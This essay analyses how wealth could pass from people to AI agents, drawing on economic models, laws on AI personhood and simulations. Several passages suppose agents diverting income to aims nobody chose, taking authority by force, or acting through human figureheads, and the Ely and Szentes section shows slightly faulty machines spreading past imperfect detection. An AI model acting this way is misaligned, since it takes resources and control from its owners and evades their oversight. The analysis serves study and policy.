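Whatever happens to growth and interest rates, someone receives the wages that AI captures. In most of the models so far, that is a human shareholder. If AI agents instead keep the money and spend it on their own aims, people can lose wealth to them even while humans still own all the shares.

### When an AI system counts as an owner

In economic terms, an AI system owns wealth if it can hold assets, controls the income from them, and spends that income on aims that the people it works for did not choose. An agent whose unspent budget goes back to its employer every month cannot build up wealth, although it can still waste money.

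An AI agent can also hold and spend money that is part of its user's wealth. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a personal assistant that gives up a hotel booking to another user's assistant in return for agent currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its own user. The user gets the benefit of what the assistant earns and saves, so the wealth is the user's.

Legal title can mislead in both directions:

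| Arrangement | Legal owner | Whose aims the income serves | AI-owned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs a company and pays out the profits | A shareholder | The shareholder's | No |
| An agent runs a company and spends the profits on its own projects | A shareholder | The agent's | Yes |
| An agent runs a company with no shareholders and funds a hospital, as its founder instructed | The company | The founder's | No |

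Ownership can also be partial. Suppose an agent runs a company that earns $100 million a year, of which $30 million goes to the shareholder and $70 million to the agent's own projects. The agent then controls 70% of the income, although the shareholder owns all the shares.

The value of that control depends on how long it lasts, and a shareholder who can replace the agent tomorrow has lost almost nothing. At a discount rate of 6% and growth of 2%, a permanent claim to the $70 million would be worth $1,750 million. If there is a 20% chance each year that the shareholder regains control, the claim is worth 70 / (0.06 + 0.20 − 0.02), or about $292 million.

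Outsiders may find it hard to tell who the economic owner is. An agent that reinvests all profits for ten years might be building up the company for its shareholder or for itself, and the accounts would look the same in either case until it spent the money.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise a contract or payment as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could delegate limited powers to other AIs. The purpose is to make every action traceable to a human owner and to give the AIs something to lose if they break the law.

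Arbel and his co-authors expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers in most cases, because managers would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. A human could therefore legally own all of a company whose goals differed from their own. Whether the company's wealth counted as AI-owned would depend on whether the owner could still take out the profits.

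An AI agent could come to keep and spend what it earns without anyone intending it. Arbel and his co-authors point out that an agent pursues a task as it understands it, and that its objectives come from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no person fully controls. An agent that wastes its owner's money through a single misunderstanding does not become an owner itself, but one that keeps directing money towards the same aim, which nobody chose, acts more like one.

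Growiec and colleagues list several ways AI could come to control what it earns. Managers might hand over authority because it raises profits or market share, or AI might take it by force. The AI could then act as a legal person, on behalf of a parent company, through human figureheads, or illegally, and most of these routes need no change in the law.

### Korinek's economy of people and machines

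Korinek's 2018 framework, which describes people and machines in the same terms, leaves legal ownership aside and asks which of them absorbs the economy's output. Output is

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T).

L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine work, A_h and A_m are their productivity, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. All output, Y, goes to maintaining, improving or multiplying people (X_h) or machines (X_m), so X_h + X_m = Y. Each group grows or shrinks in number depending on how much output it absorbs.

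The absorption frontier is the set of combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain indefinitely. To illustrate its shape with invented numbers, suppose each person and each machine needs one unit of output a year, and limited land holds output to 10 times the square root of the total work done.

| Machines | People, if a machine does one person's work | People, if a machine does four people's work |
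|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 33 | 133 |
| 100 | 0 | 130 |
| 200 | Not sustainable | 100 |
| 400 | Not sustainable | 0 |

When machines are no more productive than people, each machine takes the place of one person. More productive machines at first support a larger human population, because they produce more than they use. Beyond 67 machines, each additional one uses more than it adds, so the human population shrinks.

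The last row shows an economy with no people, where 400 machines produce 400 units a year and use all of them. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. This requires machines that can produce everything they need without human work. If output needed both human and machine work, as it does when AI is only a tool, 400 machines alone would produce nothing. The human side of the frontier also fits pre-industrial societies better than rich modern ones, where higher incomes have not led to larger families.

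An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls its resources. In a market, machines could start with an endowment or accumulate one by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside the market, they could use superior intelligence to extract money from people, or use force. Korinek gives the example of a computer virus, which absorbs resources even though it has no property rights and is not conscious.

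Machines can absorb resources without owning wealth, so counting everything they use as theirs would greatly overstate AI-owned wealth. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that technology companies such as Google and Facebook were the most tangible examples of artificially intelligent agents, and pointed to the $20 billion that such companies spent on server farms in 2018. But those companies had human shareholders, who expected the servers to earn them money. In the example economy, capital absorbs 10 a year in reinvestment, yet people own all the wealth.

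Korinek notes that the goods machines use become cheaper faster than the goods people use. If an AI agent's income grows by 5% a year while the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the agent can buy 50% more computing each year. If a person's income grows at the same rate while consumer prices rise by 2% a year, the person can buy only about 3% more. An economy could therefore grow explosively when measured in the things machines buy while growing slowly when measured in food and housing.

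### A second economy alongside the human one

Growiec and colleagues keep property rights in the picture. Leaving out taxes and transfers, their formula for people's income is

human income = wages + (1 − ζ_K) × capital income + (1 − ζ_AI) × AI income,

where ζ_K and ζ_AI are the fractions of capital and AI whose proceeds go to someone other than the country's own people. Suppose wages are 10, capital income is 50 and AI income is 40. If AI systems own 20% of the capital and keep 75% of the AI income, people receive 10 + 40 + 10 = 60. If foreign investors had the same stakes, the country's people would also receive 60. For the distribution of income within a country, Growiec and colleagues therefore treat AI ownership and foreign ownership as identical.

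The comparison with foreign owners is exact for one country's income but does not hold for the world as a whole. Foreign owners' profits remain part of people's share of world wealth because those owners are people, but AI agents' profits do not. AI agents also may not want the food, houses and holidays that other people may earn money by providing to foreign owners.

If AI systems respect human property, they and humans can both accumulate capital in what Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy. They expect the AI part of the economy to grow faster, shrinking the human share of all capital towards zero. Inequality among people might rise at first and then fall, because the largest fortunes from AI would no longer belong to people.

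In the example economy, people's wealth depends heavily on who keeps the wages that AI captures. With a 5% yearly chance that AI captures all wages, human wealth was 778, existing financial wealth was 500, and the chance of collecting the captured wages was worth 972. People still hold all 2,250 if they own the AI, but if AI agents keep the captured wages, people hold 778 + 500 = 1,278, or 57% of the total.

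| Who receives captured wages | People's wealth | People's share | People's yearly consumption after capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,250 | 100% | 90 |
| Half people, half AI agents | 1,764 | 78% | 55 |
| AI agents | 1,278 | 57% | 20 |

The last column gives consumption at the economy's present size, and the labour-claim share is 35% in all three rows.

In the bottom row, people's share of yearly consumption is 100% until capture and 22% afterwards. The 57% is the average of these two shares, weighted by the present value of consumption before and after capture. It is therefore compatible with no change in daily life so far.

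Share prices might not reflect the problem, because investors won't pay for income they don't expect to receive. If they were sure that AI agents would keep the captured wages, people's financial assets would be worth 500 instead of 1,472, and the captured wages, worth 972, would have no market price. The very high valuations of AI companies in 2026 suggest that investors expect people to collect the profits, or at least hope to sell their shares before that changes.

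### What AI owners buy

After capture, AI agents in the bottom row have 70 a year to spend. If they buy only from each other, people live on the 20 from their own capital. If the agents instead spend a tenth of their income on services from people who would otherwise have no paid work, people earn 7 a year in wages and can consume 27. Human wealth today is then about 875 instead of 778. People's share rises only from 57% to 59%, because the extra work also adds to total wealth.

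If AI agents bought land or electricity, that would raise people's income too, but only for those who own land or power stations. Everyone else might face higher rents and energy bills. Korinek saw early signs of demand from machines in the rising pay of programmers and the rising price of land in Silicon Valley.

AI agents that keep their earnings would have some reason to hire people. In Restrepo's model, an employer will pay a worker up to the cost of the compute that the worker's labour saves, and the same holds if the employer is an AI system. The wage would be above zero but could be far too low to live on.

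*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about trade. In its model, a fixed stock of money circulates among people and AI agents. Each chooses once what fraction of its money to spend with each seller, including itself, aiming to maximise its satisfaction per period in the very long run.

Suppose there are two traders, and A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products while B spends a fraction q on A's. In the long run, A has q / (p + q) of all the money. If B spends everything on A's products, A ends up with all the money if it buys nothing from B, and half if it spends everything on B's products. So A will buy from B only if a dollar spent on B's products is worth at least twice as much to A as a dollar spent on its own.

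This rules out trades that economists would ordinarily recommend. Say a person gets 1 unit of satisfaction per dollar from their own work and 10 from an AI's, while the AI gets 100 from its own work and 150 from the person's. Both value the other's products more than their own, but the only equilibrium is no trade, because 150 is less than twice 100. Even when both sides pass the test, no trade remains a possible equilibrium, since neither side gains by buying from someone who never buys back.

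Cai and colleagues then consider two people and two more powerful AI agents, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. In every equilibrium, the AIs and the people each buy only from their own group. If the two people each spent 1% of their money per period on AIs that never bought from them, they would have 37% of their original money left after 100 periods and less than 1% after 500.

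Unlike in the 57% case, AI captures no wages here, because people keep paying each other for the same work as before. Human wealth survives, but superintelligent AI does not improve human living standards.

People probably would not keep refusing the AI's products. In a related example in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, one of the two humans can either take an immediate reward of 100 from the AI or get a reward of 5 every second step by trading with the other human. The smaller rewards are worth more only to someone who discounts the future by less than about 2.6% per step. If a step is a year, the people in the example economy would take the AI's offer, because their rates of time preference are 3.4% or more.

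A more basic weakness is that Cai and colleagues' model has no prices. It fixes what a dollar buys from each seller, so a person cannot win an AI's business by charging less. In a real market, people with no customers would cut their prices, and at some point a dollar might buy more from a person than from an AI, in which case the theorem's main premise would fail.

The model also has no loans, no assets and no growth in the money supply, so people who buy from AI without selling to it run out of money. Real buyers could pay for a long time by selling land and shares, which would move existing wealth as well as future wages to AI owners.

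The results make more sense for large groups than for individual shoppers. Cai and colleagues note that one "agent" can stand for everyone in a country. A government setting tariffs on AI services has good reason to ask whether the money will come back.

### Law and practice in 2026

AI-owned wealth is close to zero in 2026. Official statistics have no category for it, and agents that handle money generally do so for a person or a company. Even if AI agents had $1 billion to spend on their own aims, that would be less than 0.0001% of the $1,152 trillion that Lange and colleagues estimated for world wealth in 2018.

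A legal person can own property and make contracts in its own name, as companies do. Several US states have moved to deny AI this status. Since 2022, twelve states have had bills that would rule out AI personhood, AI consciousness or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four of these bills have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Fox News reports that Utah's law stops courts and government bodies from recognising AI and other nonhuman entities, such as land and bodies of water, as legal persons.

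A ban on AI personhood does not stop an agent from controlling a company's bank account. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by barring AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis of the bill as introduced. Any assets associated with an AI system would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. That person would have a legal claim to the money, but finding and recovering it could be difficult.

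**Company wrappers.** Delaware's company law requires directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and his co-authors note. The state now proposes to test a new legal entity, the artificial intelligence company or AIC, described in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs and could direct it to hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court. Each AIC would have a single member, a person or another entity, who would have to give it enough capital but would otherwise not be liable for its debts.

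AICs could operate only in a supervised trial that ends after 30 months and excludes banking. Each AIC would have to keep a log of its activities, and officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a legal home in the United States, such businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the work on it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Jenkins (2026) quotes a report that a bill is likely in 2027, and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company from liability.

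Argentina's government has proposed something closer to AI ownership. It sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that the proposed companies could hold assets without having shareholders. In that case, no person would have an ordinary shareholder's claim to the profits.

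Even the most autonomous version of such a company would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. These rules make someone responsible for debts but do not by themselves determine who benefits from the income. In June, the minister Federico Sturzenegger defended the reform before a Senate committee (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It was still a bill in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

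If such companies become legal, their number will be a poor measure of their wealth. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Their owners could split a business into thousands of entities, each with so little capital that anyone harmed by one could recover little. Most of the benefit would then go to the human owners.

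Supporters of these companies think that a registered entity with assets is easier to regulate than anonymous software. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any right granted to AI, including the right to run a company without people, starts a slide towards human disempowerment. They want the law to require human control of AI systems. A register can show who is liable for a company's actions while the agent still decides where its money goes, so the two sides are partly addressing different problems.

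Banks have to identify their customers, so an AI system without legal personality cannot normally open an account in its own name, but it can use one that belongs to a person or company. It can more easily control a cryptocurrency wallet, because the wallet requires no proof of identity and anyone with the private key can spend the money. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers special currencies for agents, partly to keep a crash in agent markets from spreading. Agents could use such a currency to buy goods from people only to the extent that they could exchange it for ordinary money.

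Agents can already manage balances in simulations. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put six agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, in each of 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 units a day plus a small amount each time it used its model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but there were only three puzzles a day. The agents received no instructions on how to trade.

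In a separate world without paid work, the agents talked and voted but never gave each other energy. In the 12 main worlds with paid work, they made 86 transfers. Thirty-four of these went to agents without enough energy for the next day's charge, and 32 of those 34 were large enough to cover it. The agents also lent energy and traded votes for access to work. When the researchers let balances run out without consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds, but the agents still competed for the puzzles.

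These agents controlled what they earned, but they earned energy credits, not money, and could spend them on little except more time in the simulation. They also could not support themselves. The 72 agents in the main worlds started with a total of 2,736 units and earned only 944 more, so about three quarters of their energy came from the researchers.

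## How the split of wealth between people and AI agents evolves

Capture determines how much wealth AI agents start with. After that, their share depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with people's.

An owner's wealth grows at the return it earns minus the rate at which the owner consumes it. A person who has $1 million, earns 6% and spends 4% of the total has $1.02 million a year later. Let P be people's wealth, including human wealth, and A the wealth that AI agents control and spend on their own aims. If r is a group's yearly return and m is the fraction of its wealth that it consumes in a year, then

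growth of P = r_P − m_P

growth of A = r_A − m_A

and the ratio A/P grows at

(r_A − r_P) + (m_P − m_A).

An AI agent consumes when it spends money on its aims without acquiring an asset. For example, an agent that rents computers to search for prime numbers is consuming, while one that buys computers to rent out is investing.

Suppose people and AI agents earn the same return, but people consume 4% of their wealth a year, as the immortal family does in the example economy, and AI agents consume 1%. The ratio of AI agents' wealth to people's wealth then grows by 3% a year. If AI agents start with 1% of all wealth, the ratio must grow 891-fold, from 1 to 99 to 9 to 1, before people's share falls to 10%. This takes ln(891)/0.03, or about 226 years. If AI agents start with 43%, as in the case where people held 57%, the ratio only has to grow about 12-fold, which takes about 82 years.

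The 43% figure applies before AI agents capture wages. Once they have captured all wages, they own 78% of wealth, and people's share falls to 10% within about 31 years.

| Years from the start | People's share if AI starts with 1% | If AI starts with 43% | If AI starts with 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 57% | 22% |
| 50 | 96% | 23% | 6% |
| 100 | 83% | 6% | 1% |
| 150 | 52% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 20% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

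Someone who watched only the first 50 years of the slowest case would see very little happen.

People can grow richer even as their share of wealth falls. At a return of 6%, their wealth grows by 2% a year and doubles every 35 years, while AI agents' wealth grows by 5% a year.

The 1% consumption rate is an assumption. It is hard to say how quickly an AI agent would spend its own money, and one with an urgent aim might spend everything in its first year. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models make choices about risk and time much as textbook economic agents would, but also work that questions whether the models' preferences are stable.

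There is some reason to expect a low average consumption rate, though, because agents that spend quickly soon have little left. Suppose half of AI-owned wealth belongs to agents that consume 10% of their wealth a year and half to agents that consume 1%. Their average rate is 5.5% at first, which is higher than people's. After 50 years, the faster spenders own only about 1% of AI wealth, and the average rate has dropped to 1.1%.

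### Why the most patient owners end up with the capital

Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and economist, conjectured in 1928 that the most patient members of a society would eventually own all its capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow against future wages.

The argument is easiest to follow in an economy without growth. Households save when the interest rate is above their rate of time preference and run down their savings when it is below. Let people's rate of time preference be 4% and AI agents' 1%. At an interest rate of 5%, both save, so capital accumulates and its return falls. At 3%, people are spending their savings but AI agents are still adding to theirs. The interest rate stops falling only at 1%, and by then people have no savings left. (If the economy grows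 by 2% a year and preferences are logarithmic, the rate settles at 3% instead.)

In Becker's economy, people without capital still have their wages. In the example economy, they could keep consuming 70 of the 90 every year, and they would still own the labour-claim share, which is 78% of all wealth.

Automation removes that floor. If AI captures all wages, people who have spent their savings have nothing to live on. People who expect this would presumably save something, since under logarithmic utility no amount of consumption today makes up for having nothing later. But if they consume 4% of their wealth a year and earn 3% on it, their wealth still shrinks by 1% a year.

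People can keep up with AI agents if they consume an equally small fraction of their wealth. Suppose that foundations and thrifty families own 5% of people's wealth and, like AI agents, consume only 1% of their wealth a year. If AI agents start with 1% of all wealth, people's share levels off at 83%, nearly all of it held by those foundations and families. If AI agents start with 43%, people's share levels off at about 6%. An early difference in who receives captured wages can therefore change the split permanently.

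Becker's floor also disappears if people can borrow from AI lenders against their future wages. They could then spend the money now and hand over more and more of their wages later. The ratio could keep growing by 3% a year until people owned almost nothing, even though they still did most of the work. The legal barriers that stop workers from selling their future pay leave them uninsured, but also stop them from spending it in advance. Governments can get around those barriers by selling bonds to AI agents and repaying them with taxes on wages.

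New generations limit how much wealth can shift to AI agents, because they arrive with wages they have not yet pledged to anyone. In Blanchard's version of the example economy, 2% of people die each year, and the rate of time preference is 3.4% for people and 1% for AI agents. If both can borrow freely, the interest rate settles at 3%. At the economy's present size, people then consume about 57 a year indefinitely, and AI lenders receive the other 13 of the 70 that people earn. If the same people lived forever and had no successors, their share of consumption would approach zero.

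This protection depends on wages too. Once AI agents captured all labour income, newcomers would have no wages, and in Blanchard's model they inherit nothing. Each generation would depend on what its parents or the government chose to give it.

### Do better forecasters take everyone else's money?

AI agents might also earn higher returns than people. Economists have long argued that markets move wealth towards those who predict best. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis. They quote Paul Cootner, who argued in 1964 that traders with consistently better forecasts would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would increasingly influence prices.

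*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) gives a simple example with equally patient traders and logarithmic utility. Traders buy contracts that pay out in different events, and put more money on the events they consider more likely. After an event occurs, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they had given that event.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. AI agents know this, but people think the chance is 50%. If the event happens, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth rises by 20% (0.6/0.5). If not, it falls by 20% (0.4/0.5). Because the event happens more often than not, the ratio grows by about 2% per bet on average. One such bet a year, on top of the gap in consumption, would shorten the 226 years to about 135. If the true chance were only 52% and people still thought it was 50%, a bet on each of 250 trading days a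 year would also shorten the 226 years, to about 30.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that accurate forecasters drive out inaccurate ones under certain conditions. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that when people can trade every risk, only patience and beliefs determine who keeps a share of wealth in the long run. So patience can make up for poor forecasts. They also found that the less accurate trader may survive when some risks can't be traded.

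In a growing economy, the more patient investor does not always win. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that the survivor in such an economy is the investor with the lowest score on an index that combines accuracy, patience and aversion to risk. In the simple case without uncertainty, this is whoever will accept the lowest interest rate, ρ + ηg, where ρ is impatience, η is aversion to risk and g is the growth rate of consumption. If consumption grows by 10% a year, people with ρ = 4% and η = 1 will accept 14%, while AI agents with ρ = 1% and η = 2 would need 21%. Although the AI agents are more patient, they would spend early because they expect to be richer later, and they would lose wealth to people.

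Not every sophisticated AI trader will forecast well, either. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare two kinds of learning algorithm in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the market and shifts weight to those that predict well. A no-regret learner makes no assumptions about the market, but over time does nearly as well as the best fixed investment rule would have done. If the Bayesian learner's list includes the correct model, the Bayesian learner drives the no-regret learner out of the market. If the correct model is missing, or the Bayesian learner makes tiny random errors in its updates, the no-regret learner wins.

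People can protect themselves by not betting against better forecasters. In Massari's logarithmic example, a trader who accepts market prices as the best available forecast holds a constant share of the market and loses nothing to better-informed rivals. An index fund works in roughly this way. Copying whichever trader has done best is riskier, because the copier always switches to a new leader slightly too late. If the leader keeps changing, these delays eventually cost the copier all their wealth, even without trading fees.

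An index fund only helps with assets that people can buy, and many AI companies are private. Large investors can also earn higher returns. Trammell cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If AI agents earned one percentage point more than people, the 226 years would fall to 170 and the 82 years to 62. People could hire AI managers to earn the same returns, but a yearly fee of 1% would put them about one percentage point behind again.

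People's average return also depends on who owns the profits from automation. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, adds households' share of those profits to the ordinary return on their capital. If capital of 500 earns 6% and automation brings in another 20 a year, households earn 10% if they own all the automation profits and 7% if they own a quarter of them. In Bayraktar's pessimistic scenario, with concentrated ownership and heavy losses for low-skilled workers, automation lowers households' long-run consumption. With broader ownership and larger productivity gains, automation raises it. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these outcomes, but chose many of the model's inputs to create contrasting scenarios.

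### Machines that make too many machines

AI systems could absorb an economy's output even if people owned all of them and nobody had designed them to seek wealth. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines use electricity to produce either consumption goods or copies of themselves. Each machine wears out after one round of production. Its software sets the number of copies, h, that it makes before producing consumption goods. People control how much electricity each machine gets.

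Suppose each machine can produce three units in a round. The best machine for people has h = 1, so it replaces itself once and makes two consumption goods. Now a copying error creates a machine with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 consumption goods. If both types get the same electricity, the faulty type grows by 10% per round. Starting from one machine in a million, it catches up with the original in about 145 rounds.

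If buyers can read each machine's software perfectly, prices can keep faulty machines, those with h above 1, from outgrowing the others. Nobody pays for the faulty machines, so firms that run them have no reason to supply enough electricity for more than one copy. If all machines sold for the same price, the faulty type would spread even though buyers could identify it.

Ely and Szentes then suppose that buyers see only an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine made. Say the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and large errors are rarer than small ones. A good machine never shows more than 1.1, so buyers can safely scrap the copies of any machine that does. For one possible pattern of errors, the results are:

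| Copies made per round | Chance that buyers detect the fault | Average number of copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

The machine that makes 1.05 copies of itself dies out, but the one that makes 1.01 spreads. Halving the excess over one copy halves the machine's advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough fault always spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that this happens with any imperfect measure, however precise. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines, people consume nothing, and there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself.

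In that outcome, people still legally own every machine and all the electricity, but their property is worthless to them because the machines turn all output into more machines.

Greater precision does make faults spread much more slowly. In the example, the most successful fault needs about 2,800 rounds to grow from one machine in a million to half the total, or about 276,000 with a measure ten times as precise. If a round is the working life of a factory robot, people have thousands of years to notice. If a round is the day it takes to train and release a new model, 2,800 rounds take less than eight years.

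The proof also requires the largest measurement errors to be extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of detecting the machine that makes 1.01 copies, so only 0.96 copies would survive on average and the fault would die out. Anyone can also check whether a copy of a program matches the original without understanding the program. That would catch simple copying errors, but it would not help when one AI system trains a new one, because there is no original to compare it with.

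### When AI no longer needs people's savings

AI agents can expand quickly only if somebody pays for the machines. As long as the agents need people's savings, people can influence who keeps the income by refusing to fund agents that keep what they earn. That influence weakens after what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, when automation can pay for itself.

Breakaway can come long before AI does all the work. Suppose output is 100 a year, with 30 going to physical capital and 70 to work done by people and AI. Maintaining the machines and automating more tasks costs 20. If the owners of capital and AI save 30% of their income, their savings cover that cost once AI receives 52% of the pay for work. People then still earn 33. If AI agents instead keep what they earn and save 90% of it, while the owners of capital still save 30%, breakaway comes when AI receives about 17% of the pay and people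 still earn 58.

An economy could also automate nearly all tasks and still need workers' savings. In Edhan and Hellman's main example, the cost of automating another 1% of all tasks doubles each time the number of remaining tasks halves. Capital and AI income may therefore not cover the cost of automating the last tasks, unless automation slows as it nears completion.

Investors may start to rely less on workers' savings even earlier, while those savings are still worth having. Edhan and Hellman find that an investor who expects wages to shrink does this because finding other funding takes time and money.

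All of this could happen even if AI agents owned nothing, since human shareholders could provide all the savings. Selling shares to people at a fair price doesn't change anyone's share of wealth either. Breakaway affects the split because people lose the chance to insist on being paid before they invest.

### What could slow or stop the trend

As AI agents save more, profitable investments may become harder to find, and returns may fall. But if returns fall equally for everyone, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth still grows by 3% a year, and the lower returns can make things worse for people.

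Suppose total consumption can grow by only 2% a year, however much AI agents save. Their saving then pushes the interest rate down from 6%, when people own nearly everything, towards 3%. People still consume more each year for a long time, partly because AI agents pay high prices for the shares and land that people sell. But once people's share of wealth falls below about 11%, their consumption starts to shrink, eventually by 1% a year. Their share reaches that threshold after about 222 years if AI agents start with 1% of wealth, but after only about 28 years if AI agents start with the 78% they own after full capture.

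Falling returns would help people only if returns fell more for AI agents, for example because the agents invested mainly in data centres and built too many.

**Competition among AI agents.** Competition can eliminate AI agents' extra profits, but they still earn the ordinary return on what they own and consume less of it than people do. When one AI agent loses money to another, the money stays with AI agents. Competition would stop the ratio from growing if AI agents wasted an extra 3% of their wealth every year on lawsuits, advertising or weapons to use against each other.

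Strong competition is not guaranteed either. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high together, in experiments and in real markets. They also expect a company run by AI agents could get cheaper to operate as it grows, because its agents learn from the data they produce and the company can copy any improvement to all of them. That would favour a few very large companies.

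**Taxes.** A tax at the same rate on everyone's wealth leaves the ratio growing as before. A tax on AI-owned wealth alone can stop it. Suppose AI agents pay a fraction τ of their wealth each year and people add the money to their own wealth, of which they still consume 4% a year. The ratio then grows at

3% − τ(1 + A/P),

and people's share settles at τ/3%. A tax of 1% a year would keep it at a third, and a tax of 0.3% would keep it at 10%. If people spent the money as soon as they received it, only a tax of 3% or more would stop their share from falling. With a lower tax they would eventually own almost nothing and live on the revenue. Either way, the government has to be able to find AI-owned wealth and collect the money.

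People could also keep their share of wealth steady by saving more, so that they consume as little as AI agents do. At the example economy's present size, they would have to cut their consumption from 90 to about 22 a year.

**AI agents that pass income on.** Developers could design AI agents to give people part of what they own each year. Paying out 1% of AI wealth a year would have the same effect as a 1% tax, without a tax collector. But the wealth of agents that pay will grow more slowly than the wealth of agents that don't. If agents that give away 3% of their wealth a year start with 99% of AI-owned wealth, and otherwise identical agents that give nothing start with 1%, the two groups will own equal amounts after about 153 years.

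Human companies face a similar problem. Blume and Easley describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that firms maximising the expected value of their dividends almost certainly fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules may survive forever. After enough time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profits.

Generous agents' one advantage is that people would rather invest in them. If people reinvest as much each year as these agents give away, the agents grow as fast as selfish ones. People then own a growing stake in them but have nothing extra to spend. Selfish agents get no money from people but don't need any after breakaway.

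## How people can insure or replace lost human wealth

People can protect themselves against losing human wealth by owning assets that gain value when wages fall. Few of the people at risk can afford enough of these assets, so economists have also proposed replacing lost wages with public payments or property.

### Owning a share of what takes the wages

In the example economy, news of a 5% yearly chance of capture moved 972 from human wealth to financial wealth. Living workers lost 531 and future workers lost 441. But living people also owned all the shares, which gained 972, so as a group they gained 441 overall, although workers without shares only lost.

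Enough AI shares would have made up for that loss, but only if the worker had bought them before the news. After the news, the share price already includes the wages that AI may capture, so a late buyer gets a fair return and some protection against further bad news but does not recover the original loss.

Some of the companies that will gain do not exist yet, so nobody can buy their shares. In 2012, the economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas modelled this problem, known as displacement risk. In their model, new firms introduce new products and the economy grows, but existing firms and workers lose part of their income to the newcomers. The nearest substitute for shares in future companies is growth stocks, shares in existing companies that investors expect to expand, because these tend to do well when innovation speeds up. Investors therefore accept a lower average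 return on growth stocks, much as homeowners accept that fire insurance usually costs more than it pays back.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In its model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. In the baseline, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The rest of total consumption goes to AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private shares that the household cannot buy.

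The household can buy publicly traded AI shares. Their dividends start at 15% of total consumption and rise to 32% after a singularity. Because total consumption grows too, AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends become only 1.2 times as large.

In slightly changed notation, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend is

A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [1 − p + p(1 − ξ) × D × G].

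Here p is the yearly chance of a singularity and ξ is the chance that it causes extinction. If people survive it, the dividend grows by a factor of G and an extra dollar is worth D times as much to the household. The household's risk aversion, γ, is set at 4, so a 25% fall in consumption makes D about 3.16. Growth, g, is 2%, and β, the weight on next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, is 0.96.

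With no chance of a singularity, AI shares and other shares both cost 9.5 times their dividend. With a 1% yearly chance and no extinction risk, other shares cost 13.3 times their dividend and AI shares cost 26.5 times theirs. The exact figure for AI shares has to be calculated by working backwards from an economy in which AI companies pay nearly all dividends. The formula gives about 76, which is far too high, because it assumes that every later singularity will again multiply AI dividends by 3.2. That is impossible once AI companies already pay most of the dividends.

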